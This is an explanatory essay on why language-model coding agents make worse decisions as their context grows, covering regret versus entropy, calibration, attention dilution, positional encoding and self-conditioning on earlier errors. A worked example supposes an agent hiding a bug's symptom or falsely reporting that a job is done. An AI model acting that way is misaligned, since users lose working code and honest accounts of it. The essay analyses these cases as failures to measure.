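# How long contexts worsen the decisions of language models, and how that differs from uncertainty

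## What a language model reads when it chooses an action

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. It works as an agent when software connects it to tools that open files or run commands, and shows it the result of each action before it picks the next. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents. Agents often choose worse actions as the text they read grows longer. This decline, informally called context rot, sometimes begins at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (the word-like pieces in which a model reads text), far below the length that the models' makers advertise. A model can make a worse choice and be just as certain of it. Both the choice and the certainty depend on the information available to the model when it chooses.

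### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each with the number of its entry in the model's vocabulary. A token is on average a little shorter than an English word, but the ratio depends on the tokenizer. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words on its current tokenizer and about 750,000 on its older ones. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore holds about 55,000 to 75,000 words, the length of a short novel.

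The context is all the text a model has when it produces its next output. The context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both input and output (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Windows have become very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input can take up 922,000. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists windows of a million tokens for all four of the Claude models it covers.

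Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares the context window to working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text the company trained the model on. Training adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. An ordinary working session does not change them.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug that logs people out of a website when their login renews. The software around the model sends it this request, standing instructions, and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a request to open the file that handles logins. The software opens the file, appends the model's request and the file's contents to the context, and sends the whole text back. The model then outputs another request, this time for a second file, a search, or an edit. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message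 to the user that contains no tool request. A simple question may take two or three passes. Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives restructuring a login module as an example of a task that can take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before it returns to the user.

Within such a run, the text normally only grows. Bolin notes that in Codex each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation (caching) and charge less for it. The model still has to take the full text into account. According to *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cheaper coding agents, caching lowers the price of the repeated text but not the number of tokens processed.

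The repetition also explains why figures for an agent's token use can mislead. If each call adds *d* tokens, the context after *n* calls is *nd* tokens long, but the model has processed a total of *d*(1 + 2 + … + *n*), or *dn*(*n* + 1)/2. After 30 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, the context is 60,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 930,000. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, and found that the task that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Numbers of that size are running totals, but it is the current length of the context that affects the model's next choice.

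### How an ordinary session grows long

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a Claude Code session in which the assistant fixes this kind of login bug on the first attempt. The token counts are illustrative.

| What enters the context | Tokens | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standing instructions, saved notes, tool and skill descriptions | 7,850 | 7,850 |
| The user's request | 45 | 7,895 |
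| Contents of four files | 6,900 | 14,795 |
| Project rules that load alongside those files | 670 | 15,465 |
| Search results | 600 | 16,065 |
| The model's analysis of the bug | 800 | 16,865 |
| Two edits, with notes from an automatic formatter | 1,220 | 18,085 |
| Test output | 1,200 | 19,285 |
| Closing summary | 400 | 19,685 |

So one small, successful repair takes about 20,000 tokens, of which the user typed 45. If the repair fails, another attempt that opens the four files again, analyses them, makes two edits and reruns the tests adds about 10,000 tokens at the same rates. Three further attempts bring the context to about 50,000 tokens, and eight to about 100,000.

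Test output can speed this up a lot, because a failing program often prints far more than a working one. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of why coding agents fail, reports that GPT-5-mini's shell output was 1,497 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 21,460 on PolyBench, where Java and TypeScript projects produce long compilation errors and test reports. Adding that much output would double the length of the session in the table.

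The rereading in this example is also realistic. In *SWE-Pruner* (2026), reading files or code accounted for 76.1% of the tokens used by a small coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every task and ranked the four runs by cost. In the more expensive runs, the agent viewed and edited the same files again much more often. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews several studies of this kind, also reports that failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones, and that the extra tokens go to repeated file views and retries.

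An agent that goes wrong early needs more attempts, so the failure may well have caused the length. These results therefore don't prove that length causes failure.

### Every earlier step is input to the next one

A model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Bolin writes that Codex makes every request self-contained, so it has to resend the conversation each time. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves a transcript on the user's disk, but a new session starts without it, and the model can use only the part that the software puts back into the context. Similarly, an edit to the code is saved in the file, but the model can access it only through a record of the edit in its context or by reopening the file.

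By the third attempt at the login bug, the context contains the login file as it was before the first edit, and probably a later copy. It also contains two wrong diagnoses that the model wrote, two failing test reports, and perhaps a remark from the user that the cause lies elsewhere. The remark comes after the diagnoses but doesn't erase them, and the model's next choice is based on the whole context. The model has to work out which statements still hold. A person looking over the same log would have to do this too, but could also remember having changed their mind.

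The record may even lack the reasons for the actions it shows. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *Context windows* describes an arrangement in which Anthropic's system removes this reasoning from earlier turns once the user sends a new message, but keeps the actions and their results. A mistaken edit can therefore remain in the history after the reasoning behind it has been removed.

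### The harness and compaction

The software around the model, called the harness, builds the context, runs the tools and trims the history when it gets too long. It also adds text to the context that most users don't see. Claude Code, for example, adds the project's instruction files, and a note when a file the model has read changes on disk. Since the harness controls what the model reads, a fault in the harness can make the model seem to have gotten worse.

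Compaction is the harness's main way of dealing with a history that is about to outgrow the window. It replaces the history with something shorter, usually a summary. In an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to make the model summarise the conversation, and the summary became the new input. Codex now compacts automatically when the token count passes a set limit, and part of what replaces the history is an encrypted item that can't be read outside OpenAI's system. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025), Claude Code has the model summarise its history, with instructions to keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and to drop redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

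In Anthropic's simulated session, compaction shrinks about 14,000 tokens of conversation to about 1,700, while most of the standing instructions reload in full. The exact code that the model read earlier is no longer in its context. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the start of the conversation may be lost too, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads again. An agent may therefore do badly after compaction because part of its history is missing, rather than because it has too much history.

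### From probabilities to an action

A model does not output an action directly. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is a setting, the temperature, that controls how evenly the probability spreads. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that. A request to run the tests is a string of such tokens, and its probability given the context *c* is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

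*P*(action | *c*) = *P*(*a*₁ | *c*) × *P*(*a*₂ | *c*, *a*₁) × *P*(*a*₃ | *c*, *a*₁, *a*₂) × …

Every factor depends on the context, so any text added to the context, whether a relevant file or a stale error message, can change the probability of every action available to the agent.

There are two common ways to pick. One is to sample, so that each token comes up as often as its probability indicates. The other is to take the most probable token every time, which corresponds to a temperature of zero. Suppose that after a failed test the model gives a probability of 60% to reading the test file, 30% to editing the login file again and 10% to telling the user that the job is done. With sampling, about one run in ten ends there with a false report. If the software always takes the most probable of the three, no run does. (In practice it picks token by token, and the most probable first token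 does not always lead to the most probable whole action.)

Researchers often prefer a temperature of zero because it removes most of the chance variation between runs. Users of a finished product may not have that option. *Claude Fable 5*, Amazon's documentation for customers who run the model on AWS, lists 1.0 as the only allowed temperature, so the model samples its output. A bad action in one session can therefore be an unlucky draw from good probabilities, and it takes repeated runs to distinguish this from a change in the model's preferences. When the preferences do change, the value lost through a worse choice (regret) and the spread of the probabilities (entropy) do not always rise or fall together.

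### More room to read, and the phrase "context rot"

A session of 100,000 tokens fills about a tenth of a million-token window, so the harness doesn't need to discard anything. In one respect the agent is better placed than at the start, because it has read the relevant files and seen which repairs fail. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse, on average, with extra information, because it could ignore whatever was useless. A language model may do worse, so a window large enough to hold the whole session doesn't ensure good choices. Anthropic tells customers that "more context isn't automatically better" and that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. But it describes the decline as gradual, and says it designs Claude to keep choosing the right tool in conversations with more than 100,000 tokens of other material. Neither statement gives the size of the effect on an agent's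 decisions.

In June 2025, someone writing as Workaccount2 on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, complained that models "poison their own context" and suggested calling the effect context rot. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the comment on his blog on 18 June and credited it with coining the phrase. Workaccount2 wrote that output quality falls fastest when the context fills with "distractions and dead ends", but that even with good context the rot began to show at around 100,000 tokens in Google's Gemini 2.5. The commenter's remedy was to have the model write a summary and then give it to a new session, a manual form of compaction.

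That short comment combined a claim about what the context contains with a claim about how long it is, and later writers used the phrase for both. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a company that makes search software for AI applications, used it only for the effect of input length. The report tested 18 models on simple tasks whose difficulty stayed the same while the text around them grew. Anthropic's definition of September 2025 is narrower and concerns a model's ability to recall information from its context. The writer Drew Breunig listed four patterns, which Willison (2025) then presented as context rot in *How to Fix Your Context*. In Breunig's terms, "poisoning" is an error that enters the context and keeps coming up, and "distraction" is relying too much on a long context at the expense of what the model learned in training. "Confusion" comes from unnecessary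 material, and "clash" from pieces of information that contradict each other.

Only some of these effects require a long context. A single false statement or two conflicting instructions can mislead a model even in a short one. In coding sessions, the effects tend to occur together. An assistant that has reached 100,000 tokens after nine failed repairs has a long history, many of its own errors in that history, and several outdated copies of the same file. If its tenth attempt is bad, an observer can't tell from the attempt alone which of these caused it.

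## How a worse decision differs from a less certain one

When a model's tenth attempt at the login bug fails, it may have sampled a wrong repair by chance while the right one was still slightly more likely, or it may now produce the same wrong repair almost every time. The user sees the same failed test in both cases. Drawing several samples and choosing the most common repair helps only if the right repair is still the most likely.

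### Regret and entropy

Let *h* be the history the model has read. The model's policy, written π(*a*|*h*), is the probability that it takes action *a* given that history. Each action also has a value *V*(*a*), such as the chance of fixing the bug if the agent takes that action and carries on from there. Expected regret is the value the agent loses, on average, by drawing from its policy instead of taking the best action:

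regret(*h*) = Σₐ π(*a*|*h*) × (*V*ₘₐₓ − *V*(*a*))

Here *V*ₘₐₓ is the value of the best available action. The values depend on the actual situation, so an agent that reasons well from poor evidence can still have regret.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

*H*(*h*) = −Σₐ π(*a*|*h*) log₂ π(*a*|*h*)

The entropy of a model's choice is 0 bits when the model is certain to take one action, and about 1.58 bits when three actions are equally likely. It doesn't depend on the values of the actions. If a good and a bad action swap probabilities, the entropy stays the same, while the regret may change a lot.

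A language model can write the same action in many ways. *Agentic Diagrammatica* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents for particle physics, therefore adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that carry out the same action before computing the entropy. Otherwise, a model that split its probability between two spellings of the same test command would appear uncertain about which action to take. It can be hard to tell which actions count as the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that this depends on what the actions do to the task as well as on what the words mean.

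### A worked example

Suppose the agent has three options after a failed test. It can fix the cause of the bug (action A, worth 1), hide the symptom (action B, worth 0.6), or tell the user that the job is done (action C, worth 0). The table gives one policy for a short history and two possible policies for a long one.

| History | A | B | C | Expected regret | Entropy (bits) | Regret of the most probable action |
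|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Long, confidently wrong | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Long, undecided | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0 |

With the short history, the agent loses 0.4 on the 5% of draws that give B and 1 on the 5% that give C, for an average regret of 0.07. The confidently wrong policy has the same entropy but nearly six times the regret, so someone who tracked only entropy would miss the change. They would notice the undecided policy, which has more than twice the entropy of the confidently wrong one but only a little over half its regret.

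### What repeated sampling can repair

If the software always takes the most probable action, the undecided agent chooses A and its regret falls to zero. The confidently wrong agent chooses B every time, and its regret only falls from 0.41 to 0.40.

A majority vote over many samples has the same effect. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that such a vote converges on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, more samples only make the error more certain. The paper finds that votes usually settle within a few dozen samples. The undecided agent would need far more, because 50% and 45% are so close. By a standard approximation, a vote over 100 samples would pick A about 70% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 1,000.

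In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish bias, the tendency to pick a particular wrong answer, from variance, the inconsistency between samples. They had OpenAI's o4-mini answer each science question in the GPQA benchmark 320 times and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change.

An average success rate can't show whether an agent is making worse decisions or is only less certain. An agent that picks the best action 75% of the time might have a 75% chance in every situation, in which case voting over repeated calls can bring it close to 100%. It might instead always succeed in three quarters of situations and always fail in the rest, in which case voting changes nothing. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) contains five examples in which a single call is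 75% accurate. As votes are added, accuracy stays level in one, falls in another, and in a third falls before it recovers.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols, among all the choices it makes with confidence *p*, the share that are correct is also *p*:

Pr(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

This is a property of many decisions together. Nobody can tell from a single choice made with 90% confidence whether the model is calibrated.

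Suppose that with short histories, a model is 90% confident in each of 100 choices and gets 90 right. With long histories, it gets only 60 right. It makes 40 wrong choices whether its confidence stays at 90%, which makes it badly overconfident, or falls to 60%, which keeps it perfectly calibrated. A developer could correct the overconfident model's reported confidence to 60%. The reported confidence would then be accurate and a supervisor would know to check the work, but the model would take the same actions.

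Lin and colleagues note that a model which reports its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

The probability of an action isn't always a good measure of confidence. If two files would serve equally well, a model might open each half the time. Each choice would then have a probability of only 50%, even though both are right.

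### Why entropy is a poor guide to success

High entropy can be harmless when several actions are equally good. Suppose action B in the table were as good as A. The undecided policy would still have more than twice the entropy of the short-history policy, but both would have the same regret, 0.05. Such choices are common in real tasks, because an agent can often read files or run checks in any order. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open problem: high uncertainty at a step may mean that the agent doesn't know what to do or that several actions are valid, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

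Low entropy is harmful when the model is sure of something false. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's failure as a gap between the true situation and what the agent believes, while the agent keeps acting on that belief. In the login example, the history contains a copy of the login file from before the first edit. A model that treats this copy as current may be nearly certain about its next edit, even though that edit may target lines that no longer exist.

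Adding up the entropy of every step doesn't distinguish worse decisions from less certain ones. Oh and colleagues define an agent's total uncertainty over a run as this sum, with terms for the user's request, the agent's actions and the results that come back. They want successful runs to have lower totals, on average, than failed ones. Lin and colleagues agree that the sum is mathematically sound but deny that it estimates the chance of success. They write that a high-entropy step can be safe and that a low-entropy step can be "confidently wrong".

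An agent can accumulate 20 bits of uncertainty without loss by choosing 20 times between two equally good files, or almost none over 20 nearly certain steps, one of which deletes the wrong folder. The sum also tends to grow with every step, so longer runs look more uncertain even when each choice is as good as before. Averaging over the steps corrects for length but doesn't separate harmless uncertainty from bad decisions. Oh and colleagues found that average action entropy often predicted failure little better than chance, and *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same for several measures of uncertainty taken halfway through a run.

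Even when an agent's confidence is calibrated at each step, multiplying those confidences can give the wrong chance of success for the whole run. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, and an agent that correctly reports 50% confidence at both. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that the whole run succeeds. But if both steps depend on the same coin toss, the true chance is 50% when both succeed on heads, and zero when one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. An agent's steps depend on each other in this way because each one starts from the results of earlier ones.

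### What an ideal reasoner would do with more text

In decision theory, a longer history should not make a rational agent's choices worse in expectation if the agent can read it for free. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), which shows that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected value of the choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

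The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on be the possible results of looking. An agent that doesn't look has to pick one action to cover all of them. An agent that looks can pick the best action for each:

maxₐ Σₖ *P*(*E*ₖ) × *EU*(*a*|*E*ₖ) ≤ Σₖ *P*(*E*ₖ) × maxₐ *EU*(*a*|*E*ₖ)

*EU*(*a*|*E*ₖ) is the expected value of action *a* once the agent knows *E*ₖ. The right-hand side can't be smaller, because an agent that knows *E*ₖ can still choose the action it would have chosen without it. The right-hand side is larger whenever some possible result would lead the agent to a better action.

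For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the bug is in the login file and a 30% chance that it is in the session file. It can edit only one, so it edits the login file and succeeds 70% of the time. Suppose it then receives an error report that names the right file 80% of the time. If the report names the login file, the agent's confidence in that file rises to about 90%. If the report names the session file, the agent edits that file instead, with about 63% confidence. Overall, it now succeeds 80% of the time.

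The same example shows that evidence can properly make an agent less certain. A report that names the session file raises the entropy of the agent's belief about the bug's location from 0.88 to 0.95 bits. The agent is still right to switch, because the login file now has only a 37% chance of being the cause. On average over both possible reports, the entropy falls to about 0.65 bits. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) states the general rule that the expected entropy after an observation equals the entropy before it minus the information that the observation carries about the question. An ideal reasoner's entropy therefore cannot rise on average, though a single surprising result can raise it.

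(These are entropies of a belief about the bug, whereas the table gives entropies of the policy. The ideal agent has a definite best action even when it is unsure where the bug is, so its policy can have zero entropy.)

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, points out that Good's result requires the agent to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the action with the highest expected value, and that learning must not change what the actions are worth. Reading a plot summary, for instance, can make a crime novel less worth reading. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee can fail when the agent's actions change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, as happens in some games. The theorem is also about average results, so one bad choice after new evidence doesn't prove that the model read the evidence badly. A report that names the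 wrong file can mislead even a perfect reasoner.

If adding irrelevant text makes a model choose worse, the fault lies in how the model processes its context. Pages of documentation for an unrelated program don't change where the bug is or what an edit is worth, so an ideal reasoner would hold the same beliefs and make the same choice after reading them, in every case and not just on average. I. J. Good treated the evidence an agent already holds as a record that it can consult, and this description fits an agent's history well.

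Models do show this fault, even on short questions. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), unrelated passages changed both the accuracy and the confidence of models that should have ignored them. Passages from a completely different field did less damage than off-topic passages from the same field. One explanation the paper considers is that the models don't recognise the closer passages as irrelevant. An agent's history is full of related but irrelevant text, because most of it concerns the same project as the current decision.

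### The term "context uncertainty"

Some writers describe the decline itself as a form of uncertainty. Menzo and colleagues split the entropy of an agent's actions into three parts:

total entropy ≈ task uncertainty + context uncertainty + execution uncertainty

Task uncertainty is doubt about what to compute, and it shrinks as the agent reads more of the instructions. Execution uncertainty is the variability that comes from writing out a calculation token by token. Context uncertainty is the paper's name for the way attention and retrieval get worse as the context grows. The paper concludes that an agent works reliably if the text needed to specify the task is much shorter than the length at which this decline begins. It uses this sensible design rule to argue for giving agents compact notes when they need them. The paper describes the formula for the rule as approximate, and its graph is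 a sketch that doesn't show measured data.

The formula only captures declines that raise entropy. In the three-action example, if the task and the way the agent writes its actions stay the same, context uncertainty must account for the whole change in entropy. It rises by about two thirds of a bit for the undecided agent but not at all for the confidently wrong agent, which loses nearly twice as much value. If the long history made that agent even surer of B, at 98%, context uncertainty would fall. The formula could also penalize the agent for responding to the error report that properly sends it to a different file, if its policy became less certain in line with its beliefs.

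### Telling the cases apart

A researcher can separate these possibilities by stopping an agent just before a decision, saving the exact history and a copy of the project, and sampling the model's next action many times from that point. The sampling doesn't change the project because the harness doesn't run the proposed actions. The researcher then groups proposals that amount to the same action and uses their frequencies to estimate the policy and its entropy. This also works for commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available, though it takes many samples to measure rare actions. Hägele and colleagues used at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments to get stable estimates of bias and variance.

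The next step is to find out what the most common action, or modal action, is worth. The researcher runs it from a fresh copy of the project, does the same with the alternatives, and compares how often each leads to a working repair. The expected regret then splits into two parts:

expected regret = regret of the modal action + value lost by not always taking it

For the confidently wrong agent this is 0.40 + 0.01, and for the undecided agent it is 0 + 0.23. If the first part is large, the model's most likely action is the wrong one, and more samples won't help. If the second part is large, a vote or a lower temperature should help. If entropy is high but both parts are small, the agent is choosing between options that are about equally good.

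To measure the effect of length, the researcher has to repeat all this with a shorter history that leaves out only irrelevant text. If the shorter version also lacks a test result or a remark from the user, a change in the policy may be a proper response to the different evidence. The researcher also has to be able to restore the situation, which is easy enough with a folder of code, but Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world usually can't go back to an earlier state. For an agent that sends emails or places orders, researchers would have to measure the value of its actions in a simulation.

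## What attention and training lead one to expect

An ideal reasoner would ignore irrelevant text, but in most language models every token in the context enters the calculation of the next one. Researchers have proposed four main reasons why a longer history might make that calculation worse. The relevant text may get too small a share of the model's attention. It may lie at a distance from the current token that was rare in training. The history may contain mistakes that the model copies. Long agent histories may also be rare in the training data. These explanations differ on which choices should get worse and whether the model should also become less certain.

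### Attention as a shared budget

Current language models consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and two lists, a key and a value, for each token it can draw on. The score of token *j* measures how well its key matches the query:

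*s*ⱼ = *q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the lists. Softmax, the formula that turns a model's final scores into probabilities, also turns these scores into weights that add up to one (here with no temperature setting). The head outputs the weighted average of the values. Suppose one token out of *n* holds the fact the agent needs and scores 10 points higher than every other token. Its weight is *e*¹⁰ / (*e*¹⁰ + *n* − 1).

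| Tokens in the context | Weight of the relevant token |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 50,000 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

The token matches the query as well as before, but attention is divided among more tokens. Keeping its weight at *w* requires a score advantage of ln(*n* − 1) + ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)), which is 14.7 points for a weight of 0.96 at 100,000 tokens. The weight falls to one half at about 22,000 tokens if the advantage is 10 points, and at about 163,000 if it is 12. Dilution therefore predicts a gradual decline, which comes at longer contexts when the evidence stands out more clearly, rather than a universal threshold at 50,000 or 100,000 tokens.

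*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that a longer text is more likely to contain an irrelevant token that scores high by chance. In a coding session, irrelevant tokens can also score high because they belong to outdated copies of the relevant line. If eight such copies score as high as the current line, the current line can get at most a ninth of the attention weight, however short the context.

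### Dilution measured inside models

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small model to name the document that answers a query, then tested it with between 500 and 10,000 documents in its context (about 45,000 to a million tokens). As the context grew, the relevant document's share of the attention output in the layer where the model selects its answer fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. The layer's total attention output shrank by only about a third, so later layers still received a strong signal, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

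With 5,000 documents, at least one attention head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the model answered only 18.8% correctly. A version of the model that sharpened the attention scores as the number of documents grew, and let later layers read only the 256 most promising documents, reached about 20% accuracy with 10,000 documents. Because changing the attention restored much of the accuracy, dilution must have caused part of the failure. But the model had trained with only 256 documents at a time, so the largest tests were also far beyond what it was trained on.

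Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, found the same effect in a small model trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. When they gave it 64,000 tokens, the entropy of its attention weights rose from 4.44 to 7.07 nats, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over nearly 1,200 tokens instead of about 85. Sharpening the attention scores, without retraining, raised the model's accuracy at finding one planted item in 64,000 tokens from 1% to 100%. When the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, sharpening raised accuracy only from 0% to 21%. An agent that has to work out which version of a file is current faces a problem more like the second.

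### Why the simple sum exaggerates

A real model has many heads and layers. An early layer can copy a fact into the representations of later tokens, so that the model doesn't have to pick it out of 100,000 tokens again. Training can also produce larger gaps between attention scores. Some attention goes to tokens with no useful content, especially the first ones in the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) interprets this pattern as a learned way to keep the representations of different tokens from blurring together.

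Developers also build in corrections. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods that multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with context length, including one used in the Qwen models. The paper proves, in a simplified model of attention, that the factor should grow like log *n*. If it grows more slowly, the tokens become nearly indistinguishable, and if it grows faster, each token attends only to itself. Other theories give factors ranging from the square root of log *n* to the square of log *n*. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) explains the disagreement by showing that the right factor depends on how many other tokens score close to the highest-scoring one. A correction that suits ordinary prose may therefore be too weak for a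 history full of near-identical files.

### Diffuse attention and uncertain choices

Attention entropy describes how widely a head draws on the context, and it can vary separately from the entropy of the model's policy. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only −0.19 between attention entropy, adjusted for context length, and next-token entropy across 97,995 tokens. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), attention entropy rose during an answer in all four models tested, but output entropy rose in two and fell in the other two.

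Dilution therefore predicts higher regret, but not whether entropy will rise or fall. In the login example, the user's remark that the cause is elsewhere may get very little weight. The model may then be nearly certain that it should edit the login file again if the rest of the history consists of edits to that file, but it will be uncertain what to do if the rest of the history favours no particular action.

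Attention can also stay concentrated but fall on the wrong text. Hu and colleagues tested a design called Native Sparse Attention, which limits how many blocks of text each token can attend to. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, its attention entropy changed by only 0.31 nats, but the share of cases in which at least one of its rankings put the needed block first fell from 29% to 10%.

### Distant positions

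Attention scores based on content alone would not show how far apart two tokens are. Most current models add this information with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Once a query and a key have both been rotated, their score depends on the distance *m* between them:

*S*(*m*) = Σₙ *A*ₙ cos(*m*ωₙ + φₙ)

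The content of the two tokens sets *A*ₙ and φₙ, and ωₙ is the speed at which pair *n* rotates. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives a typical case in which, over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair turns more than 5,215 times and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. Fast pairs help the model tell neighbouring positions apart, and slow pairs keep its preferences between tokens stable over long distances.

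This arrangement can fail in two ways. A change of distance alone can reverse which of two tokens scores higher, or a shift of one position can change the score too little to detect. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every preference between two tokens has at least one of these problems beyond some length. They also measured both weaknesses inside Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adjusting the fast rotations, without retraining, improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and up to 25 in Llama-3.1-8B. A reversal can direct attention strongly to the wrong token, so it doesn't necessarily make the model more uncertain.

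Training adds a further problem, because it contains far more short distances between tokens than long ones. A sequence of *L* tokens has *L* − *i* pairs at distance *i*, as An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* With 2,048 tokens, 2,047 pairs are direct neighbours and only one pair spans the whole text. Short documents make long distances even rarer. In a widely used training corpus, distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5% of the total. The team trained one model on sequences of 2,048 tokens and another on sequences of 4,096. Each could use a context of 1,280 tokens once its training had included that distance about 100 billion times. The team also raised Llama 3.1 70B's scores on long-context benchmarks by more than 10 points, again without retraining, by replacing rare distances with common ones when the model ran.

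Developers have since lengthened the training texts. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), for example, describes a model trained in stages at up to 32,000, 128,000 and 512,000 tokens. Such a model has seen tokens 100,000 apart in training, but it may rarely have needed to connect them. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) notes that many long documents are mostly a series of independent passages. According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), which rotation speeds a model learns to rely on depends on how far apart the tokens that affect each other are in its training text.

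The model's design also matters. Hu and colleagues trained two versions of a sparse-attention model on 8,000-token texts. The version with standard RoPE found no planted items at 16,000 tokens, while the other, which kept only the faster rotations, found 99% at 512,000.

If distance is the problem, an instruction from the start of a long session should lose influence, while a test result that has just come back should not. (Models also tend to miss evidence in the middle of a text, which distance alone doesn't explain.)

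### Copying from the history

Language models pick up patterns from examples in their context. If a prompt contains five questions with one-word answers, the model will usually give a one-word answer to the sixth. When the context is an agent's history, the examples are the agent's own earlier actions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the best-understood mechanism for this, a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the text reads A B C A B. A head in an early layer adds information to each token about the one before it, so the representation of C records that it followed B. At the second B, a later head, called an induction head, finds the token that followed B last time and raises the probability of C. When researchers disabled induction heads in small attention-only models, the models learned less from their context. The mechanism is more complicated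 in larger models, and this evidence doesn't show that it causes coding agents' mistakes.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how the probability of a failed tool call changed in six small models once the history recorded the call and its error message. Among four candidate actions, the failed call's probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the wording of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and bigger models may make better use of error messages.

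A model that imitates earlier errors in its context should end up repeating them confidently, though it may become less certain first. Suppose a model gives 90% to the right repair and 10% to a wrong one, and each copy of the wrong repair in the context multiplies that repair's odds by nine. After one copy the two repairs are equally likely, and after two the wrong one has 90%. Entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 and then returns to 0.47, while regret rises with each copy.

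On this account, length does harm only because a longer session has room for more mistakes. Three copies of a failed edit in a short history should do more damage than 100,000 tokens of correct work. A long history can even help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes in-context reinforcement learning, in which the context contains the model's earlier responses and their scores, and new responses improve as this record grows.

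It is harder to tell how often imitation causes real failures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed agent runs for signs of self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors after one's own earlier errors. It estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). Examining failed runs can't rule out that an agent repeated a mistake because it misunderstood the task the same way both times.

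### Long agent histories in training data

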